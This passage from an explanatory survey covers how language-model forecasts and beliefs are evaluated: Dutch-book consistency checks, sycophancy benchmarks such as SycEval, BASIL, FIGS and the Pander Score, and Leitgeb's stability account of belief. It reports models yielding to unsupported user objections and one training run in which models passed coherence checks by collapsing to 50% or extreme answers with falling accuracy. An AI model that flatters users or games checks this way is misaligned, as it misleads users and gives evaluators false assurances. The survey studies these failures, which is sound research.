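Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if a trader could make a guaranteed profit of one cent or more from the forecaster's answers. A forecaster that gave 50% to an event and 60% to its negation would lose one cent. The same ten-point error costs more near certainty, so a forecaster that gave 89% to an event and 1% to its negation would lose 5.7 cents. The larger loss seems right, since 89% for the event implies 11% for its negation, which is a very different forecast from 1%.

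A guaranteed loss is also directly connected to accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The two 60% forecasts score 0.26 if either party wins and 0.36 if neither does. Two forecasts of 50% would have scored 0.25 in every case, so the forecaster could have improved its score without learning anything about the election.

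More generally, any set of inconsistent forecasts can be replaced by a consistent set that has a better total Brier score whatever happens. But individual forecasts can still get worse. If the Democrat wins, for example, lowering that party's probability from 60% to 50% makes that forecast worse.

### Do more consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy in practice, Paleka and colleagues needed questions resolved too recently for the models to have seen the answers in training. They collected 242 from prediction websites and generated 1,000 from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. They used these to build sets of related questions for ten checks. The forecasters were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most of them tested both with and without written reasoning.

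The table shows how strongly the average guaranteed profit on each check correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Prediction websites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Pr(A) = Pr(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
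| And-or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Pr(A and B) is no higher than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no lower than Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is no lower than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
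| Double conditional | Pr(A and B and C) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × Pr(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks look like good predictors of accuracy. Other checks either don't predict accuracy or are negatively correlated with it. On the news questions, for example, forecasters that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster that runs 400 simulations of the world, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

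These numbers come from only 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions. The 12 aren't independent, because several are the same model with and without reasoning. Even with 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so that very bad ones wouldn't inflate the correlation.

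A stronger model may be both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had a correlation with their Brier scores of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten consistency checks combined did only slightly better, so MMLU would have been almost as useful for choosing between forecasters. The conditional check did clearly better than either.

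### A forecaster that always says 50%

Imagine a forecaster that answers 50% to every question without reading it. It passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the paraphrase check, because its answer never changes. It also passes the Bayes check that Fluri and colleagues used, because both products are 0.25. Three of their four checks would therefore give a perfect score to a forecaster that knows nothing. (The fourth asks for quantities rather than probabilities, but giving the same number for every year would never break the rule that a total can't fall.)

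A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question fails the conditional check. If Pr(A) and Pr(B given A) are both 0.5, then Pr(A and B) should be 0.25, not 0.5. A trader could exploit this difference for a guaranteed profit of about seven cents, seven times the threshold for failure. The forecaster also fails the double conditional check, where it should answer 0.125, and the "but" check, which would require 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5. It passes the other seven of the ten checks.

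On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. On the website questions, the two conditional checks again have the highest correlations, while the "but" check is near the bottom. With so few forecasters, this could be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if the other checks reward a model for staying close to 50% when it has no basis for a forecast.

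Paleka and colleagues point out that always saying 50% would pass some of their checks, but they expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. No constant answer can pass both the negation check and the conditional check, because the first requires 50% and the second requires a number equal to its own square, which is either 0% or 100%.

But a slightly more elaborate forecaster passes all ten checks in the table by treating every simple event as an independent coin toss. It gives 50% to A and to B, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B", and 50% to "B given A". The checks test whether a model handles logical structure correctly, and this forecaster can do that by recognising words such as "and", "or" and "given", with no knowledge of elections, wars or football. Its Brier score on simple questions is still 0.25.

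Confidences close to 100% cause a similar problem. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family how confident it was in its answers to two-step questions. Its confidence in the whole answer should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second step, given the first. The stated confidences missed this rule by only 0.06 on average, but only because nearly all of them were close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. The model failed a different check. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

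Matta and colleagues then measured confidence by how often the model gave the same answer in 16 samples. Once the model has been told the answer to a question's first step, the second step should be at least as easy as the whole question, so confidence should be no lower. By the sampling measure, it was lower in 31% of questions, compared with 4.9% for stated confidence. The model therefore looked much less consistent when confidence was measured by sampling, though some of the 31% may be noise because 16 samples give only a rough estimate.

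### Testing all the rules at once in 2026 models

A forecaster could pass all ten checks and still break some other rule. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a complete test based on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that no Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. So if a tester searches every possible combination of bets and finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

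Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, carried out this test on 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 different events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. A computer then found the largest guaranteed profit:

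profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the size of the bet on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the bets, and the profit is what the trader makes under the outcome that is worst for the trader. The limit on the total size of the bets keeps the profit finite. By this measure, the forecaster that gave 60% to both parties would lose 0.10.

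In one real example, a model gave 40.00% to the range just below zero, 38.33% to the range just above it, and 81.67% to the two combined. The parts add up to 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the combination makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, although the test included newer models. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, the test could reliably tell 101 apart by coherence but only 32 by accuracy.

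The two rankings were nevertheless very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's overall figures, but it comes from one narrow task. Some of the models may also have memorized the actual stock returns in training, which would make their answers both accurate and coherent and so strengthen the correlation.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B most closely. They asked it each question five times, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Its answers to different questions were still logically inconsistent with each other, and averaging over the repetitions made little difference because the repeated answers rarely varied.

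Irrelevant remarks made the answers more incoherent, sometimes about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a measurable effect. Incoherence increased most when the user expressed optimism or offered a guess of 70% while admitting it was uninformed.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. A model that sees the whole list can make its probabilities add up, which may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models. That paper compares the probabilities a model gives to the different possible outcomes of a single event. When users ask questions in separate conversations, the model can't see the other questions, so a test that asks everything together can overstate how consistent its advice will be.

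The method also works when nobody can know the answer for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008. The first Brier scores for these forecasts can't be calculated until 2027, and the last until 2035.

### Faulty checks and undetected errors

A violation proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the tester assumes. One of Fluri and colleagues' paraphrase pairs is doubtful. The first question is whether the share of Cavendish bananas in "global exports" will fall below 50% by 2035, and the second is about "worldwide banana exports" before 2035. Read literally, the first covers exports of all goods and might include the year 2035. Most readers would see what the questions mean, but a model could give them different probabilities without contradicting itself.

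This risk is greater with automatically generated questions. Paleka and colleagues give an example whose title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but under the detailed rules a landing as late as the end of December 2030 counts. A negation based on the title would cover a different period from one based on the rules. The researchers used GPT-4o to reject unsuitable questions and badly formed sets, but a model can miss mistakes like this one. As genuine violations become rarer, faulty questions account for a larger share of the apparent violations.

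Forecasts that influence events raise another difficulty. If a government acts on a model's warning of a famine, it may prevent the famine. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't allow for such cases, because they treat the event as independent of the forecast.

A model can also make errors that no check finds. Suppose the best available forecast for an event is t, and a model gives t + e₁ to the event and 1 − t + e₂ to its negation. The negation check measures only e₁ + e₂, so it misses errors that cancel. A model that overrates the event by 30 points and underrates its negation by 30 points passes. A paraphrase check measures the difference between the errors on two wordings, so it misses any error that both wordings share. A firm false belief produces both kinds of error. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every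 stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Training a model to pass the checks

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, a developer might hope to improve a model's accuracy by training it for consistency. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes something similar, with extra rewards based on a model's predictions about related questions. However, the model might learn to pass the consistency checks without becoming more accurate.

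Paleka and colleagues tried a version without training. Their program sends GPT-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, calculates the consistent probabilities that a trader would move the prices to, and returns the corrected answer to the first question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other rules or accuracy. These results are compatible with the guaranteed improvement in Brier score because the guarantee applies to the whole set of related forecasts, and the program returns only one.

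Training a model for accuracy can make it more consistent overall but less consistent on some checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small Qwen model trained on the real outcomes of forecasting questions, with no reward for consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, its average guaranteed loss fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

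In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions and penalized it whenever a trader could profit by betting on its answers. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. Incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model became coherent by giving answers that ignored the facts, and its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. It either assigned every statement a probability of 50% or assigned extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

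Training can therefore produce the 50% forecaster, at least when the penalty covers only negations and rewordings, because such a forecaster passes both checks. Contrast-Consistent Search guards against this by requiring the two probabilities to be far apart, but that requirement would not rule out extreme probabilities that are consistent with one another and false.

To prevent collapse, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten new runs avoided collapse, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still collapsed. The remedy also depends on an answer key, because the Brier penalty can be calculated only for statements already marked true or false.

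## When a model changes its answer: reasonable revision or instability

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the model gives up its answer at once, it probably had no firm view, but if it keeps the answer through several objections, it seems to have a belief, although a false one. Persistence under challenge can therefore seem like a good test of belief, and a tester can use it without knowing the right answer.

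A model should change its answer when given a good reason. If it has named another city as Australia's capital and the user pastes in a page from the Australian parliament's website that names Canberra, it should switch. A raw count of changed answers doesn't separate changes like this from those made without good reason, so a model that ignores everything users tell it gets the best score.

Even a bare objection can be a reason. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and users question 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. Once a user questions the answer, the probability that it is right falls to:

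0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

But if a tester questions every answer, the objection carries no information, and the model should stay at 80%. The model usually can't determine which case applies.

### Sorting changes with an answer key

Many tests use the answer key to sort changes. They treat a move from right to wrong as yielding and a move from wrong to right as a correction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, first ask a question without comment and then choose what to measure according to whether the answer was right:

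| First answer | The user only disagrees | The user supplies evidence for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yielding, if the model changes to a wrong answer | Not scored |
| Wrong | Not scored | Rational updating, if the model changes to the right answer |

To apply pressure, they name a wrong answer and ask whether the model is sure. As evidence, they give the model a reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. They also presented the same note as the user's claim by putting "I think" in front of it. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which cover common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and numerical reasoning.

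| Model | Yields to pressure | Corrects, given a reference note | Corrects, given the note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B yielded least by a wide margin, but it also corrected the smallest share of its mistakes, which the first column alone does not show.

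The correction rate matters even more after training. When Ma and colleagues trained the models to keep right answers under pressure, the models often became worse at accepting evidence. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its correction rate with a reference note fell by 53.7. Training for both goals together reduced the problem, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both for at least one set of questions.

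### What the key leaves out

A model that drops a wrong answer merely because the user objected is unstable, even though the change looks like an improvement when graded against an answer key. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" and a change from right to wrong "regressive", and counts both as sycophancy whatever the reason for the change.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a progressive change, from a wrong answer to a right one, can mean little. In its experiment, the user told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that its answer was wrong and named another, without giving any argument. When the model's first answer was wrong and the user named the right one, the model adopted it 77.8% of the time. When its first answer was right and the user named a wrong one, the model adopted that 43.5% of the time. When the user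 objected without naming an answer, the model corrected its mistakes only 12.1% of the time. So in most cases where the model switched to the right answer after the user named it, it was probably just repeating what the user had said.

Scoring against an answer key can also count a reasonable change as an error. If a reputable atlas lists the wrong capital for a country, a model that changes its answer to match the atlas is wrong for a good reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that testers should judge a change by the support available for it at the time, since the model doesn't have access to the answer key.

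Many questions have no answer key, so if a user persuades a model that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, the tester can't classify the change as yielding or correction. For a model that is always wrong, the yielding rate is undefined because its denominator is zero, as with the flip rates in an earlier section.

### Two flaws in a benchmark's wording

The results of a test of changed answers also depend on how the user objects. On mathematics questions, SycEval reports a sycophancy rate of 61.75% when the objection comes before the model's answer and 56.52% when it comes afterwards, and attributes the difference to timing.

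Gupta and colleagues found that SycEval's early and late objections differ in content as well as timing. SycEval has four strengths of objection, and at the two weakest, only the early objection names an answer. The researchers added a late objection that also names one, and tested three small models in five setups. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, in how often the model's final answer matched the one the user favored.

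| Model and question format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When both objections named an answer, three of the five setups showed the opposite of SycEval's result. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the commercial models that SycEval used, so they can't say how much of the published difference comes from naming an answer.

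The other flaw is that results can depend on where the prompt tells a model how to format its reply. When the researchers moved an instruction to answer with a single letter from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions. In a free-text version, they moved SycEval's own instruction without changing its wording. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way 5.1 points less often, while the move had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. The placement of a routine instruction in a benchmark could therefore change which model looks more stable.

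Temperature also affects how often a model appears to give way. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each prompt because a model that gives way one time in five would appear never to do so at temperature 0.

### Conversations in which the model should change its mind

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated ten-turn conversations. In one example, a user believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the user only says "I need you to take my side", the model should still say that nobody has shown the delay was deliberate. It should change its view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. A language-model judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the model had grounds for what it did.

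SYCON Bench, an older test, counts how often a model changes sides, but this count can include good behavior and miss bad behavior. The researchers examined it using 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence. GPT-5.6-Luna changed sides in 25 of them. The FIGS judge found that 14 of these changes were correct updates, and it faulted the model's behavior in the other 11 conversations for reasons unrelated to the change. It also faulted nine of the 30 conversations without a change of side, because the model had accommodated the user all along.

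These figures depend on the FIGS judge, and Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that SYCON's scoring wasn't designed for their scenarios. The scenarios also can't show which models update best, because none of the eight leading models in the main FIGS evaluation ever broke the rule about updating on evidence. The small models in Ma and colleagues' study, however, often failed to correct themselves.

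Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 mathematics and medical questions, using its strongest objection, which includes a made-up citation. GPT-4o graded the replies and found 93 changes between right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same replies and found 40. Only 29 changes appeared in both counts. Even with an answer key, the count can depend on the grader, who has to decide whether a free-text reply matches the key.

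In nine of Gemini's 40 changes, the model went from a wrong answer to a right one and the FIGS judge found no sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues call these valid corrections. But the objection included a made-up citation, so the model may not have had a good reason to change, even though its final answer was right. It may have rechecked its work and found the mistake, or it may have trusted the citation.

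### Comparing a revision with the model's own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, do without the answer key. They ask whether a model's new view follows from probabilities that the model itself has given. Bayes' rule says how probable a claim X should be after evidence E:

P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model gives two negotiators a 40% chance of reaching a deal. It also says that one of them has a 60% chance of sending a friendly message if they are going to reach a deal, and a 30% chance if they aren't. After a friendly message, the probability of a deal should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. The tester now asks the model for that probability in three ways:

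| The prompt contains | Model's answer | Distance from 57% |
|---|---|---|
| The message | 65% | 8 points |
| The message, and "Emma believes they will reach a deal" | 70% | 13 points |
| The message, and "I believe they will reach a deal" | 80% | 23 points |

BASIL measures the shift in log odds, ln(p / (1−p)), between the prompts. Replacing Emma with the user shifts this model's log odds by 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which is the part of the shift that only the user causes. BASIL also measures the Bayesian error, or distance from P*, and combines it across questions as a root mean square.

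They applied the method to predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. All six models, most of them small, moved significantly further towards an opinion when it came from the user rather than a named third person. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move a 50% estimate to 52% and 76% respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion caused a shift of 0.32 and attributing it to the user added only 0.08, so most of the model's shift towards the user's opinion also occurred when the opinion was someone else's.

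The models were far from Bayesian even when they weren't given anyone's opinion. Their errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the user's opinion raised or lowered them by at most 0.06. A smaller error isn't always an improvement. If the model in the example had answered 45% after the message and 55% after the user's opinion, its error would have fallen from 12 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues describe such cases as right for the wrong reason.

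They also report that error rose when a model that had already overreacted to the evidence moved further towards the user's view. This follows from how they selected the cases, because a model already above P* must get further from it by moving up.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers. The extra shift caused by the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift caused by a third person rose from about zero to 0.66. The training made the model respond more similarly to the user and to other people, partly by making it more responsive to other people.

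### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

Another test needs neither an answer key nor an estimate of how strong the evidence is. In the example, the friendly message has a 42% chance of arriving and would raise the probability of a deal from 40% to 57%. If it doesn't arrive, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 28%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 40%:

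0.42 × 0.571 + 0.58 × 0.276 = 0.40

A rational agent therefore can't expect its view to move in a particular direction. If it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The "expected evidence" check on forecasts in the previous section applies the same rule.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to look for reasoning that merely reinforces a model's starting view. They collect a model's earlier and later probabilities on many questions and fit a line:

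later probability − earlier probability = M × earlier probability + constant

M, the Martingale Score, should be close to zero if earlier views don't predict revisions. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to move up relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a view that starts at 80% moves, on average, four points further up than one that starts at 40%.

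The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Across models and instructions, 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the debates, which have no answer key. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, but the study didn't establish this link for paper decisions.

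A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is rational, because a model that never revises its answers also scores zero. The test does detect an erratic model, whose second probability is unrelated to its first. M will then be about −1, because high first answers will usually fall and low ones will usually rise. Random errors in measuring the first view also lower M, but by less, so they can hide some entrenchment.

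A model that updates correctly can also get a positive score if its first probabilities are too cautious, because the martingale property only describes what an agent should expect given its own beliefs. Suppose a model says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will usually push the first group up and the second group down, so M will be positive even if the model follows Bayes' rule at every step. The link with worse forecasts suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation, because such revisions should improve forecasts.

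The experiments cover a model's own reasoning and leave pressure from users to future work. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes sycophancy as the conversational counterpart of this bias, in which a model's replies keep moving the user towards what the user already thought. Applying the test to a model under challenge would need care, because a tester who always objects to the model's answer pushes it away from its first view. A model that reasonably treats objections as evidence would then revise in a direction predictable from that view.

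### Sycophancy as part of ordinary updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy, at least on factual questions, is part of how a model generally uses information in its prompt, though people often explain it as an attempt to win the user's approval. The model errs by giving the user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

Researchers gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favor of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when they were told that the source had usually been right before. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

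The researchers tested the approval explanation directly by telling the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. This made little difference. One result does suggest a special role for the user: models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. BASIL found the same.

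Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had first got wrong, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. With these included, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but much of its resistance to users seems to be resistance to suggestions in general, because it resisted the credible source almost as often. That could be stubbornness, or Opus 5 could be more confident in its answers, in which case it should need stronger evidence to change them.

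Experiments inside two small open models support the same conclusion. The researchers identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that contributed to yielding to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviors seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights. This may help explain why Ma and colleagues found it so hard to train away one behavior without damaging the other.

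### How much is a user's opinion worth?

All these tests of user influence depend on an assumption about how much evidence an opinion provides. BASIL's P* accounts for the friendly message but not the user's opinion. Suppose the user is three times as likely to predict a deal when one is coming as when one isn't. The odds of a deal after the message are 4 to 3, and the user's opinion should raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. The model's answer of 80%, which BASIL scored as 23 points too high, would then be correct.

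BASIL's other measure partly avoids this problem by treating Emma's opinion as ordinary testimony and counting only how much further the model shifts when the opinion is the user's. But it assumes that the user knows no more than Emma, and a user who says "I believe they will reach a deal" might be one of the negotiators.

A user's claim might also be less reliable than another source's. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 79.9% of its mistakes when Ma and colleagues supplied a reference note, and 56.4% when the same text began with "I think". Some caution about the opinion is reasonable, since a reference note sounds more authoritative. But the model could have checked the facts in the text against what it already knew, whoever supplied them.

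Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to choose questions for which a bare opinion carries no evidence. Their 349 claims are about the world at large, such as whether social media makes teenagers anxious, and users are unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't. They also remove prompts that contain new evidence. For each claim they fit a line:

log odds of the model's expressed support = constant + β × log odds of the user's apparent belief

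The Pander Score is the average β, multiplied by 100. If one user seems 30% sure of a claim and another seems 70% sure, a model with a score of 20 might express 50% support to the first and 58% to the second. Among the leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user set a task that assumed the claim was true, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19.

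Zero is the ideal score only if opinions provide no evidence. Even a stranger's view on a factual question often provides a little, so the best score may be slightly above zero. Because Botas and colleagues remove prompts that contain evidence, a model that weighs evidence well and one that ignores it could both score zero.

### Asking for a probability or inferring one

BASIL relies on the probabilities that a model states when asked. Atwell and colleagues treat these probabilities as commitments that a user can see, and don't claim that they reveal an inner state. But the numbers depend on how the tester asks. The user caused an extra shift of 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B when the researchers asked once at temperature 0, and 0.35 when they took five samples at a higher temperature. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a Bayesian error of 0.26 when the researchers asked for a probability, and 0.51 when they asked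 how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome.

Botas and colleagues object that a stated number may not match the confidence a model expresses in ordinary conversation. They therefore have other language models read each reply and estimate how strongly it supports the claim. The Martingale Score also relies on such a judge. The judges in the Pander Score are fairly coherent. When they rated the same reply against a claim and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of only 0.03. This shows that the judges follow the negation rule, but it doesn't test whether the models being evaluated do.

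These scores also depend on which model writes the users' messages. Botas and colleagues had two models write them, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation with one writer's messages than with the other's. That is a large difference, since the leading models' scores span only 28 points. The order of the models stayed almost the same, however, so the scores are better for comparing models on the same prompts than for measuring how far any one model defers to its users.

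## Repeating an answer and holding a stable belief

A model can give the same answer every time, and keep it when a user objects, without holding a stable belief. A program that always picks option A would do both. If a question about Australia's capital lists Sydney as option A, the program, which has no beliefs about Australia, will pick Sydney however often the tester asks.

Two other systems come closer to having a belief. One is the model from the first section, which merely picked up "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from a bad quiz page and repeats it when a prompt resembles that page. The other names Sydney in every wording and language but doesn't apply that answer to related questions. When a user asks where to send a new ambassador, it recommends Canberra, because embassies belong in the capital. The table shows whether each system sticks to Sydney as the tester changes the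 question.

| | Same prompt | Options reordered | New wording, same order of options | Question about a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks option A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Memorised sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ignores consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Believes that Sydney is the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody draws every consequence of what they believe, so a test of consequences shouldn't require a model to draw them all. A model may also fail such a test because it can't work out what follows from a belief. It would be fairer to use consequences that the model handles well elsewhere. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it places the ambassador to France in Paris because Paris is the capital, but places the ambassador to Australia in Canberra, that counts against its believing that Sydney is the capital.

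A model could pass all these tests and still drop the claim as soon as it considered where Australia's parliament meets. Philosophers have a precise account of when a belief persists as related questions are considered.

### Belief as probability above a threshold

The account starts with degrees of belief, which are the probabilities an agent assigns to claims. On the simplest view, called the Lockean thesis after John Locke, an agent believes a claim if it assigns the claim a probability above some threshold.

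This view allows beliefs that can't all be true. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. With a threshold of 99%, an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win.

A probability also doesn't show how easily the agent would change its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares an irregular coin from an archaeological dig with a euro coin. Someone who is certain that the euro is fair may give heads a 50% probability for both coins. Ten heads in a row should raise that probability for the old coin but leave it at 50% for the euro.

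### Leitgeb's stability requirement

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that a rational agent believes a claim if its probability is not just high but stably high. The probability must stay above the threshold t given any claim x that the agent doesn't disbelieve:

Pr(P given x) > t, where Pr(P given x) = Pr(P and x) / Pr(x)

Disbelieving x means believing that x is false. The agent therefore has to consider both the claims it believes and the claims it is undecided about.

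Here is an imaginary model with a threshold of 0.6:

| | Parliament meets in Canberra | Parliament meets elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sydney is not the capital | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the Lockean thesis, the model believes that Sydney is the capital, because the probability it gives this, 0.70, is above the threshold of 0.6. On Leitgeb's account, the model doesn't believe it, because the model is undecided about where parliament meets, and the probability that Sydney is the capital falls to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 given that parliament meets in Canberra.

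The requirement also removes the contradiction in the lottery. An agent who believes that ticket 1 will lose can't rule out every other ticket, because one has to win. If it hasn't ruled out ticket 2, for example, it doesn't disbelieve that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2. Given that claim, ticket 1 has only a 50% chance of losing, so the agent can't believe that it will lose. More generally, Leitgeb shows that an agent who meets the requirement also believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs.

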